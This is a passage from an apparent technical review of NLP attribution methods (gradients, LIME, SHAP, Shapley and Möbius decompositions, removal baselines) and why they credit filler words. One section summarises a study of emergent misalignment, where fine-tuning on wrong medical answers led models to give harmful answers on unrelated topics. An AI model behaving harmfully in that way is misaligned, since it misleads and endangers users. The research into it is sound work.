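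Gradient scores don't always favour filler words. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) tested whether attribution scores could predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They scored how much each of ten words contributed to the next-word predictions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. Prepositions and similar words had the lowest average scores in all three models, and the other function words also scored near the bottom. An average per word doesn't rise just because a word is common, whereas a count of how often a word scores highest can.

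Rahimi and colleagues studied next-word prediction rather than classification, so their result doesn't contradict the e-SNLI findings. They also found that words at both ends of the ten-word window received the most credit. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", "a" is the first word, so its high gradient score could be due to its position rather than its being an article.

### Training on random labels

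To separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, one needs texts in which neither the word nor its position is informative. The random-label study by Kamp and colleagues used three artificial datasets of 20-token texts. In one, the texts were random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops. In another, they contained only full stops and commas. In the third, each text was a random ordering of punctuation marks, with none repeated.

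The researchers randomly gave each text one of two labels and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on 8,000 texts from each dataset. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then used the same six methods as in the e-SNLI comparison to find the top-scored token in each of 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should pick each of the 20 positions, and each kind of token, about equally often.

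To measure departures from this, Kamp and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If a method picked the full stop in 75% of the texts made of full stops and commas, its distance from an even split would be 0.22. At 90%, it would be 0.38. The study applies this distance in three ways:

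- Bias-agg compares a method's choices, pooled over the ten training runs, with an even spread.
- Bias-cons compares the choices from different runs with each other, so a low value means that the same pattern returns whatever the seed.
- Bias-attr compares a method's choices with those of the other five methods on the same model.

The table gives Bias-agg for each dataset, with BERT before the slash and ModernBERT after it.

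| Method | Position: "table", "the", full stop | Position: full stop, comma | Position: all marks | Token: "table", "the", full stop | Token: full stop, comma | Token: all marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
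| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, no final multiplication | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its choices were heavily concentrated at the start of the text. Token biases were mostly smaller on the first two datasets, although the plain gradient reached 0.30 for ModernBERT on the texts containing "the". These distances measure how uneven a method's choices were but don't identify which token it favoured, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the method favoured "the".

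The model also affected these biases. ModernBERT, the newer model, had lower position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but higher token bias in 15 of 18.

Even changing the random seed changed the pattern of bias. The average distance between runs on position was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. On tokens, it was 0.19 for BERT and 0.23 for ModernBERT. All four values are well above what random choices would produce. The formula for a gradient is the same in every run, so part of the bias must come from the trained network. The formulas must also contribute, because the methods disagreed on the same network.

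Kamp and colleagues go further and conclude that the bias probably comes from the method rather than the model, because the labels were random and no token or position could help predict them. But an attribution explains the model's output, not its accuracy. A network can pick up a chance pattern in 8,000 texts or keep a tendency from its initial weights. If this makes its output rise with the number of commas, a method that highlights commas is faithful, even though the model's accuracy stays at 50%.

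Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests could have helped to settle this. On the dataset with all the punctuation marks, removing the top token changed the average probability by at most 0.01, and keeping only that token changed it by at most 0.07. The plain gradient scored 0.00 on both tests despite its strong biases, so neither test revealed them. One explanation is that the models barely reacted to the text at all. Every ranking would then do equally well, and tiny differences in score would determine which token ranked first.

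According to the study, however, this check tracks the probability of the assigned label. Because the labels are random, a comma that pushes the output towards one class raises that probability in about half the texts and lowers it in the other half. The changes cancel out in the average even if each one is large. Tracking the probability of one fixed class and averaging the size of the change would show whether the models ignored their input.

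The study also tested whether the method that differs most from the others is the one to distrust. That method was also the furthest from an even spread in all six position comparisons and in four of the six token comparisons. This is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it will also be far from them.

### When the answer depends on something missing

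In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues used real sentences and a task the models could learn, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of every trio. Both models got nearly every answer right. Since each sentence appeared equally often in first, second and third place, the top-scored tokens should have come equally often from each place. With BERT, they came slightly more often from the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. With ModernBERT, they were spread more evenly overall, though on causal texts its position bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP.

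The highlighted words also differed. LIME, applied to BERT, mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". Integrated gradients, applied to ModernBERT, picked some causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate". These examples differ in both method and model, so we can't tell from them which one was responsible.

Function words and punctuation took more of the top places in non-causal texts than in causal ones. A model may label a text as non-causal because it contains no "because" or "as a result of". No word in the text is then the reason for the label, but some word still has to rank first. A filler word may rank first only because the method scores the words that are present and cannot score missing ones. Its rank would then not be evidence about the model or of an error in the formula.

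Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with images. They trained models on bird photographs in which a watermark or other alteration marked one of two classes. Explanations often located a watermark better when it was present than when the model was responding to its absence. An auditor who sees filler words highlighted should therefore check whether the model assigns the predicted label by default.

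### Resetting the classifier

Another way to tell whether the method or the model is to blame is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports this test on BERT and three related models, using four datasets of news headlines, film reviews and biographies. The researchers replaced the final classification layers of each trained model with random ones. For comparison, they also trained a second copy of each model, starting those layers from different values. They then measured how much the top 25% of tokens overlapped, as the percentage of tokens in either set that were in both.

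| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and reset models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, resetting the classifier changed the top tokens little more than retraining it did. With SHAP, the reset made a large difference. For comparison, two random selections of tokens would overlap by about 14%. If "the" ranks high both before and after a reset, it's probably not because of something the final layers learned about the task.

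This result doesn't settle whether the method or the model is to blame, because the reset model kept the encoder, the large network that turns words into vectors. An encoder that responds strongly to "wonderful" may pass a strong signal to any layers placed on top of it, including random ones. The 69% overlap is therefore weaker evidence against gradient scores than it seems. Randomising the encoder as well would be a better test, and the researchers list it among the next steps.

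The methods also did well in removal tests on the reset models, whose final layers were random. For every method, removing tokens in order of importance changed the predicted label sooner than removing them in random order. With BERT on short film reviews, the SHAP order took about half as many removals as the random one. This suggests that an explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing useful. The paper treats the result as a failure of the methods, but a reset model still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that most affect that output.

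### Planting the signal in the articles

When labels are random, no word helps predict them. Zhou and colleagues built the opposite case, in which only filler words help. They trained a recurrent network with an attention layer, a design older than BERT, on 12,000 beer reviews in which only the choice between "the" and "a" revealed the label.

The network classified more than 97% of the test reviews correctly, so if attention weights measured importance, almost all of the attention should have fallen on the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% on average. This is the reverse of the usual complaint, because the explanation underrated filler words that decided the answer. A reader of the heat map would have concluded that the model was using the whole review.

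The method is clearly to blame in this case, since the design guarantees what the model used. The error probably comes from information mixing, which affects recurrent networks as well as transformers.

A harder version of the test kept the informative articles in only one half of each review. In the other half, the researchers changed every article to "a" or "the" at random, making them uninformative. In the first run with the signal in the first half, all the attention fell on the informative articles, but over eleven runs they received only 15.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. With the signal in the second half, the informative articles received 12.0% and the uninformative ones about 12.6%. All of these models were more than 97% accurate, so a clean heat map from one run is weak evidence of how the same method's next heat map will look.

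Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select a few words as the explanation and then classify the text from those words alone. When every article carried the signal, all but one of these models selected almost exactly the articles, while the exception tended to pick the first few words of the review. When half the articles were uninformative, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included some useless ones and missed some useful ones, especially if they were trained by reinforcement learning.

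The text experiments cover attention and rationale models, not gradients, LIME or SHAP. The experiments on bird photographs tested those three, and none consistently gave full credit to the altered regions. SHAP came closest, on average placing 69% of the credit on regions that covered 40% of the image. Image results may not carry over to words, but they are a reason to test these methods on planted articles before trusting them to find one that wasn't planted.

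### Stitching together texts with known labels

Planted signals require a specially trained model. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, worked with existing ones. They joined two or four sentences or reviews into one text, half of them from the class to be explained and half from other classes. They used only pieces that the model had classified correctly on its own. Credit in favour of the chosen class should fall within the pieces from that class, and credit against it should fall within the others. The TextFocus score is the share of all credit that lands where it should:

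$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{C_{+} + C_{-}}{C_{+} + C_{-} + W_{+} + W_{-}}$$

$C_{+}$ and $C_{-}$ are the amounts of positive and negative credit in the correct pieces, and $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ are the amounts in the wrong ones, all divided by piece length. A method that assigned credit at random would score about 0.5.

The researchers tested versions of DistilBERT fine-tuned on short film reviews, long film reviews and tweets expressing emotions. Integrated gradients scored 0.92, 0.83 and 0.94 on the three tasks, and LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. The other four methods (plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP) scored about 0.5 on all three. When a randomly initialised model replaced the one fine-tuned on short reviews, the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51. Its high score therefore depended on what the model had learned, not on a fixed bias such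 as giving more weight to the start of a text.

When a method scores 0.5 on sentences that the model classifies correctly, the method is more likely to be at fault than the model. Mariotti and colleagues note some exceptions, such as a positive review that contains a criticism, which is real evidence for the other class.

The test is too coarse to judge filler words, though. Suppose someone joins "a gorgeous movie" to "a dull script" and asks for an explanation of the positive label. An explanation that gives all its credit to "gorgeous" scores 1, but so does one that credits only the first "a", because the test checks only which sentence the credit falls in. A method can therefore find the right sentence but choose the wrong word in it, which may help explain why integrated gradients did well on this test but poorly on e-SNLI in the 2024 comparison by Kamp and colleagues, both times with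 DistilBERT. The baseline may matter too, since the TextFocus experiments used the one that had worked best for integrated gradients.

### Unassuming words that matter in training

None of these tests shows how often a model actually depends on words that look unimportant. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) offers related evidence from training data. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Its data were 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers.

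Their method scores the tokens in the training answers, not the words in a prompt. A token's score is how much the fine-tuning raised the model's log-probability of producing it:

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the token and both probabilities take the question and the preceding tokens into account. For a version of Llama, medical terms were rare among the top-scored tokens. Words that made the advice sound more certain or less serious were common, including "only", "just", "fine" and "completely".

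Masud and Parvez then trained a smaller Llama model on the same text but did not train it to predict the top 40% of tokens, which stayed in the text as context. The rate of harmful answers to non-medical questions was 0.4%, compared with 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% when they left out a random 40%. With Qwen, another family of models, the three rates were 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4%.

The experiment shows that the top-scored tokens mattered as a group, but not that "only" or "fine" would matter alone, because the researchers masked them along with many other words. The masked tokens were also harder to predict than average, so masking them removed more of the training signal than the random mask did. In Qwen, controlling for how predictable the words were removed most of the excess of confident-sounding words among the top scores. These results also don't measure how a trained model uses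 such words in its input. Still, dismissing the scores because the words looked trivial would have meant missing a set of tokens that made a large difference to the model's behaviour.

### A dry run with two datasets

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real model. The developer first trains a model that has to use known features and checks that the method highlights them. For filler words, one such model isn't enough, because a method that always highlights articles would pass a test in which only the articles predict the label. The developer also needs a second dataset, in which a content word predicts the label and the articles vary at random. A method that gives the articles high scores on the first dataset and low scores on the second is responding to what the model uses.

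The biases in the random-label study changed with both the model and the seed, so the dry run should use the same type of model as the real one and repeat the training with several seeds. Even then, it shows how well a method performs overall, not whether its explanation of a particular sentence is right. Checking that still requires replacing words in the sentence and seeing how the real model responds.

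## How do interactions between words end up in single-word scores?

Two formulas can credit different words in the same phrase, even when both are calculated correctly, because they divide the words' joint effect differently. Their rules for dividing it are easier to compare after splitting the model's output into the effects of single words and the effects of groups of words.

### Splitting an output into effects

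Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, minus its output for an empty text. A single word's effect is its output when shown alone, $m(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$. The interaction of two words is whatever they do together beyond their separate effects:

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$$

The same subtraction works for larger groups. A group's effect is its output minus the effects of all the smaller groups inside it, which comes to

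$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call $m(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend. The effects of all the groups within a text add up to the model's output for that text, however complicated the model is. As Fumagalli and colleagues point out, no other set of effects does this for every subset of the words.

A full decomposition takes as much computation as exact Shapley values, since a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. Like the scores, the effects depend on the baseline. They describe how the output changes when words are removed, not how the network computes it.

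Here is an invented sentiment model with three words, "not", "bad" and "the". Positive outputs mean praise.

| Words present | Output | Effect of exactly this group |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 0.4 | +1.0 |
| the, bad | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| not, the | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad, the | 0.4 | +0.3 |

"Bad" alone lowers the output by 0.6. Adding "not" raises it to 0.4, so the pair has an interaction of +1.0. Adding "the" to "bad" instead lowers the output by another 0.3. The effects of "bad" and the two pairs add up to 0.1, but the output for all three words is 0.4, so the remaining 0.3 is the interaction among all three. It reflects the fact that adding "the" to "bad" lowers the output only when "not" is missing.

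### Three scores for the same word

The word-alone score, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all use these effects and differ only in how much of each one they count:

$$\text{alone}_i = m(\{i\}) \qquad \text{LOO}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T) \qquad \text{Shapley}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The word-alone score excludes every interaction. Leave-one-out includes the full value of every interaction that involves the word. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words in it.

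| Score | not | bad | the | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.4 |

The word-alone score for "not" is zero, even though "not" turns the criticism into praise. Leave-one-out gives "not" the highest score, but its scores add up to 1.7 when the output is only 0.4, because it counts each two-word interaction twice and the three-word interaction three times. The Shapley values add up to 0.4. Two of the formulas give "bad" a negative score, while leave-one-out gives it a positive one. The positive score is also correct, because adding "bad" when "not" is already present raises the output from 0 to 0.4.

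"The" gets a Shapley value of −0.05, although removing it from the full text doesn't change the output. The value is the sum of half the −0.3 interaction between "the" and "bad" (−0.15) and a third of the +0.3 interaction among all three words (0.1). The three words can be added in six orders. "The" changes the output only in the order "bad", "the", "not", so all of its credit comes from the fragment "the bad".

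Whether that counts as over-attribution depends on what the reader wants to know. The score for "the" should be zero if it measures what the word does in the full text, but not if it shows whether the model ever responds to the word, because the model does respond to it in "the bad". However, a response to an artificial fragment is weak evidence about real sentences, and this problem gets worse in longer texts. In a 20-word text, only 5% of the Shapley value's weight falls on removing the word from the full text. The rest falls on removing it from texts already missing at least one other word.

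The formulas also give different scores on real models. Fumagalli and colleagues scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" with a model trained on film reviews. "But" had a negative score when shown alone and a positive one under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value. It had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". The model apparently used "but" much as a person would, to discount the complaint before it, though a reader might dismiss such a short function word as filler.

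In a master's thesis, *The Weighted Möbius Score*, Jiang (2023) derives all three formulas from the same decomposition and found a similar pattern in the larger version of BERT. In "This movie was not bad", both "not" and "bad" had negative effects alone and a strong positive interaction. Jiang also applied the decomposition to the vectors inside the network. Across 100 film-review sentences, interactions made up a larger share of the total in the lower layers and disappeared by the last one, where the classification token accounted for almost the whole effect. Information mixing would produce this pattern, so scoring late-layer vectors instead of words hides interactions without removing them.

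### The same split for gradient methods

Gradient methods never remove words, so it is less obvious what they do with interactions. Deng and colleagues worked this out in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point, here the baseline $b$. A typical term is a coefficient times a product such as $(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$. Terms that contain a single input make up that input's independent effect, $\psi(i)$. Terms that contain exactly the inputs in a group $S$ make up the group's interaction effect, $J(S)$:

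$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

Deng and colleagues prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend when missing inputs take their baseline values, so calculus and word removal lead to the same decomposition. They then show that all fourteen methods compute a weighted sum of these effects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

The methods differ only in the weight they give each interaction. For an interaction among a set $S$ of inputs that includes input $i$, leave-one-out uses a weight of 1 and the Shapley value uses $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the set. Integrated gradients divides each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents. It splits $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ into two fifths, one fifth and two fifths, while the Shapley value gives each input a third. For text, the inputs are the individual numbers in each word's embedding,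 and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers.

The researchers propose three principles. A faithful method should account for almost all of the output, credit an effect only to the inputs involved in it, and distribute each effect exactly once.

| Principle | Methods that break it |
|---|---|
| Account for almost all of the output | Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| Credit only the inputs involved | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor, removing whole patches |
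| Hand out each effect exactly once | Leave-one-out, Prediction Difference, removing whole patches |

LRP and Deep Taylor pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image, and Prediction Difference is leave-one-out averaged over several replacement values. Six methods satisfy all three principles: the Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over several baselines), Deep SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT. The analysis doesn't cover LIME, attention weights or the plain gradient.

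In this framework, Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input as using only a word's independent effect, but its scores can still include interactions because the method takes its gradient at the full text, where the other words are present. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each input is 1, so each input gets a score of 1. With a baseline of zero, the whole output is an interaction, so gradient times input counts it twice, as leave-one-out would.

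### How a method can pass and still credit "the"

Under the second principle, a word can't receive credit for an effect it has no part in. In the invented model, "the" has a part in two effects, −0.3 with "bad" and +0.3 with both other words, so it can receive a share of each. The third principle requires only that the shares add up. A method could give "the" all of the −0.3 and none of the +0.3, with scores of 1.3 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and −0.3 for "the". These add up to 0.4, and the method would satisfy all three principles. It could also satisfy them with any other score for "the" from −0.3 to +0.3.

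The principles therefore show when credit goes to words outside an interaction, but they don't determine how much each word inside it should get. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally among those words, which is a convention about fairness rather than something the analyst can measure in the model. It gives "the" and "bad" half each of their joint −0.3, even though "bad" lowers the score on its own and "the" does not.

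Sometimes it is right to split an interaction's effect equally among its words. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) discusses a model that has learned "raining cats and dogs" as a single pattern meaning heavy rain. If masking any one of the four words destroys the pattern, each word gets a quarter of its effect, including "and". A heat map that shaded "and" as darkly as "cats" would look strange but would be faithful to that model.

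Deng and colleagues say that satisfying the three principles doesn't make a method ideal. In their experiments, methods that satisfied all three usually had lower infidelity on small networks that read handwritten digits, and were slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. They didn't run a comparable test on text, where satisfying the principles doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of words. Integrated gradients satisfies all three, yet on e-SNLI it put punctuation among the top four tokens about as often as chance would.

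### Why leave-one-out seems to miss interactions

The complaint that leave-one-out ignores interactions comes from texts in which words duplicate each other. Compare the "either feature" model with one that outputs 1 only if both features are present:

| Model | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either feature enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

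In the "either" model, each feature alone has an effect of 1, and their interaction is −1 because adding the second feature doesn't change the output. Leave-one-out gives each feature a score of zero because it adds the interaction to the feature's own effect, and the two cancel.

Jiang tested a realistic case in which OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had to join the last letters of two names. The prompt contained one worked example, "Bill Gates", with three sentences of reasoning. Jiang deleted these sentences in every combination and measured accuracy on 77 names that the model had got wrong when all three were missing.

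| Sentence in the worked example | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter of "Bill" | 1.000 | 0 | 0.407 |
| Last letter of "Gates" | 0.987 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Joining the two letters | 0.571 | 0 | 0.193 |

The sentence about "Bill" was enough by itself to get all 77 names right. Its interactions with the other two sentences were −0.987 and −0.571, and the interaction of all three was +0.558, so the "Bill" sentence's leave-one-out score was 1.000 − 0.987 − 0.571 + 0.558 = 0. The leave-one-out scores correctly show that any one sentence could be removed without loss, so Jiang goes too far in calling them entirely uninformative. They would mislead only someone who concluded that all three could be removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same result in a team of AI agents. When every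 agent has a duplicate, the team scores 14 with or without any one of them, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero.

Redundancy matters for filler words because they tend to occur several times in a text. In the beer reviews where every article indicated the label, deleting one article would leave the same signal in the others. Each "the" could therefore get a leave-one-out score of zero even if the model used nothing but articles.

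The Shapley value avoids these zeros, but it gives the same scores whether two features depend on each other or duplicate each other, as the last column of the first table shows. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove more generally that Shapley values can be fully trusted only for models without interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data, meaning a model that only adds up separate contributions from each feature. If it is as accurate as the original model, Shapley explanations are generally safe for that data. If it is clearly worse, the original model probably relies on interactions that Shapley values don't distinguish. The check concerns a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the score for "the" in one sentence is right.

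Zheng and colleagues try to separate the two cases by adding a second kind of effect, an "or" effect, which is present as long as any word in the group remains. For "boring and disappointing", a single "or" effect between the two adjectives can replace two separate effects and a negative interaction. But different mixes of "and" and "or" effects can describe the same model outputs. Zheng and colleagues choose the mix whose effects have the smallest total strength, so a finding that two words are redundant depends partly on this preference for simple descriptions.

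### Where LIME fits

LIME's scores depend on how much weight its linear fit gives to each shortened text. The standard software uses this weight, called the kernel:

$$w(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{|S|/d}\big)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$|S|$ is the number of words that remain out of $d$, and $\sigma^2$ sets the kernel's width. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, examined both extremes. With a very narrow kernel, only the full text and the texts missing one word have any real influence on the fit, and LIME approaches leave-one-out. Lin and colleagues checked this numerically but did not prove it. With a very wide kernel, all subsets count equally, and LIME becomes the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other words:

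$$B_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}$$

A word therefore gets half of each pair interaction, as with the Shapley value, but only a quarter of each three-word interaction. In the invented example, the Banzhaf values are 0.575 for "not", −0.175 for "bad" and −0.075 for "the". They add up to 0.325 instead of 0.4. The value for "the" is 1.5 times its Shapley value, because "the" gets a smaller share of the +0.3 three-word interaction, which partly offsets its share of the interaction between "the" and "bad".

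LIME's default kernel for text is very wide ($\sigma^2 = 25$). It gives even an empty text 96% of the weight of the full one, so it hardly favours texts close to the original. On the invented example, this setting gives "the" a score of −0.074, almost exactly its Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues also found a close match with 10 to 25 features.

LIME's usual description as a local explanation is therefore misleading for text. Under the Banzhaf value for a 20-word review, more than 99% of the comparisons keep between 4 and 15 of the other 19 words, so whether removing "the" from the complete review changes the model's output has almost no effect on the word's score. A narrower kernel would correct that, but duplicated words would again score zero. These calculations assume that LIME uses every subset and no penalty for complexity. In practice, it fits a sample of subsets, and the scores would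 shift if many of them were nearly complete or nearly empty.

### When a phrase and its words disagree

All of these scores depend on what counts as a word. If the analyst treats "not bad" as a single unit in the invented example, the Shapley value gives 0.4 to "not bad" and 0 to "the". The credit for "the" disappears because merging the words rules out the fragment "the bad". The phrase's score of 0.4 also differs from the total of 0.45 that "not" and "bad" got as separate words. Similarly, adding up scores for pieces of a word can give a different result from scoring the word as a unit.

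Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to effects that involve some words of a group but not all of them. They define a group's score by giving it a share, in proportion to its size, of every effect that includes the whole group. The sum of the words' Shapley values then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \underbrace{\sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{|G|}{|T|}\, m(T)}_{\text{score of the group } G} + \underbrace{\sum_{T \text{ covers only part of } G} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\, m(T)}_{\text{conflict}}$$

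For "not bad", the group's score is 1.0 from the pair plus two thirds of 0.3, or 1.2. The conflict is −0.6 from "bad" alone and −0.15 from its half of "the bad", or −0.75. These sum to 0.45. The group's score measures only the words' joint effect and leaves out the separate effect of "bad", so it does not estimate how much the phrase changes the output. Adding "not bad" raises the output by only 0.4, with or without "the".

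If no effect covers only part of a group, the conflict is zero and the model treats the group as one unit. Zheng and colleagues use this to measure how well a phrase holds together. They take all the effects that involve its words and calculate what share of their total strength comes from effects covering the whole phrase. This share is 0.62 for "not bad" in the invented example. When they trained small networks on functions with known interactions, the share averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did.

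On film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored about 0.74 with BERT and 0.75 with LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.43 with BERT. These are single examples, and the researchers chose by hand which ten words of each sentence to analyse. The measure could still help explain why a filler word is highlighted. If "and" gets a high attribution score in "raining cats and dogs" and the whole phrase scores high on this measure, the credit probably comes from the idiom. If the phrase scores low, the credit comes from other effects, which the analyst can look up.

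## What else puts credit on words the model does not use?

In the invented example, "the" got its Shapley credit from the fragment "the bad", which hardly anyone would write. Undeserved credit can also come from the replacement word, the baseline, random sampling, the rules for passing scores back through a network, or the position preferences that Kamp and colleagues measured.

### Reacting to the damage

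*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a comma gets too much credit. A sentiment model gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma before "great" with a padding token, which normally fills unused space after a text, lowered the probability to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. If the comma's score is the drop in probability, it scores 0.089 with the padding token and 0.002 with "a". Most of the larger score is probably a reaction to the padding token.

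Critics of such tests usually object that they can't show whether confidence fell because information was lost or because the text became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that this is not ambiguous for a given trained model, since replacing the word did change the output. They worry instead that the training data may not have determined how the model reacts to the replacement. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words, and an analyst scores each word by subtracting the model's output for a mask token from its output for the word. The model never saw a mask token in training, so its output for one depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. If one training run gives the mask token a 0.5 probability of being positive and another gives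 it 0.7, a neutral word at 0.5 scores 0 in the first run and −0.2 in the second, although both models treat the word identically.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds on each of two datasets. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each method and measured accuracy. Hiding tokens from the attention mechanism and replacing them with mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, all-zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them did.

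Averaging over replacements from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Filling half a review with fluent new words can change its meaning, while the test still counts the original label as correct. Low accuracy is therefore doubtful evidence of unnatural input here, though Hase and colleagues interpret it that way.

Their solution is to also train the model on a copy of each training text that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

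Retraining also changed the results of removal tests. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search for the best words to keep reached a sufficiency of −1.5 points with ordinary models. This means the models were slightly more confident with the selected words alone than with the full text. With the retrained models, the same search did worse, at 15.4 points. Some selections had probably looked sufficient because of how ordinary models react to fragments.

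Like other kinds of retraining, this doesn't help someone auditing a model already in use. It might also make the model rely more on filler words. Since the fragments keep their labels, the model learns to guess from whatever remains, which could include an article such as "the" that is slightly more common under one label.

Mask tokens avoid the problem only if the model learned to handle them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) says that mask replacement in language models creates no out-of-distribution artefacts. Kim and colleagues had rejected it as out of distribution because a classifier never sees mask tokens during fine-tuning. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test of the general version of Gemma, masking put most texts out of distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model trained on masked text, so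 a mask token is a meaningful baseline for it. Models that only learn to predict the next word have no equivalent baseline.

### When the replacement is too predictable

Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalisation, which replaces a word with many plausible alternatives and averages the results:

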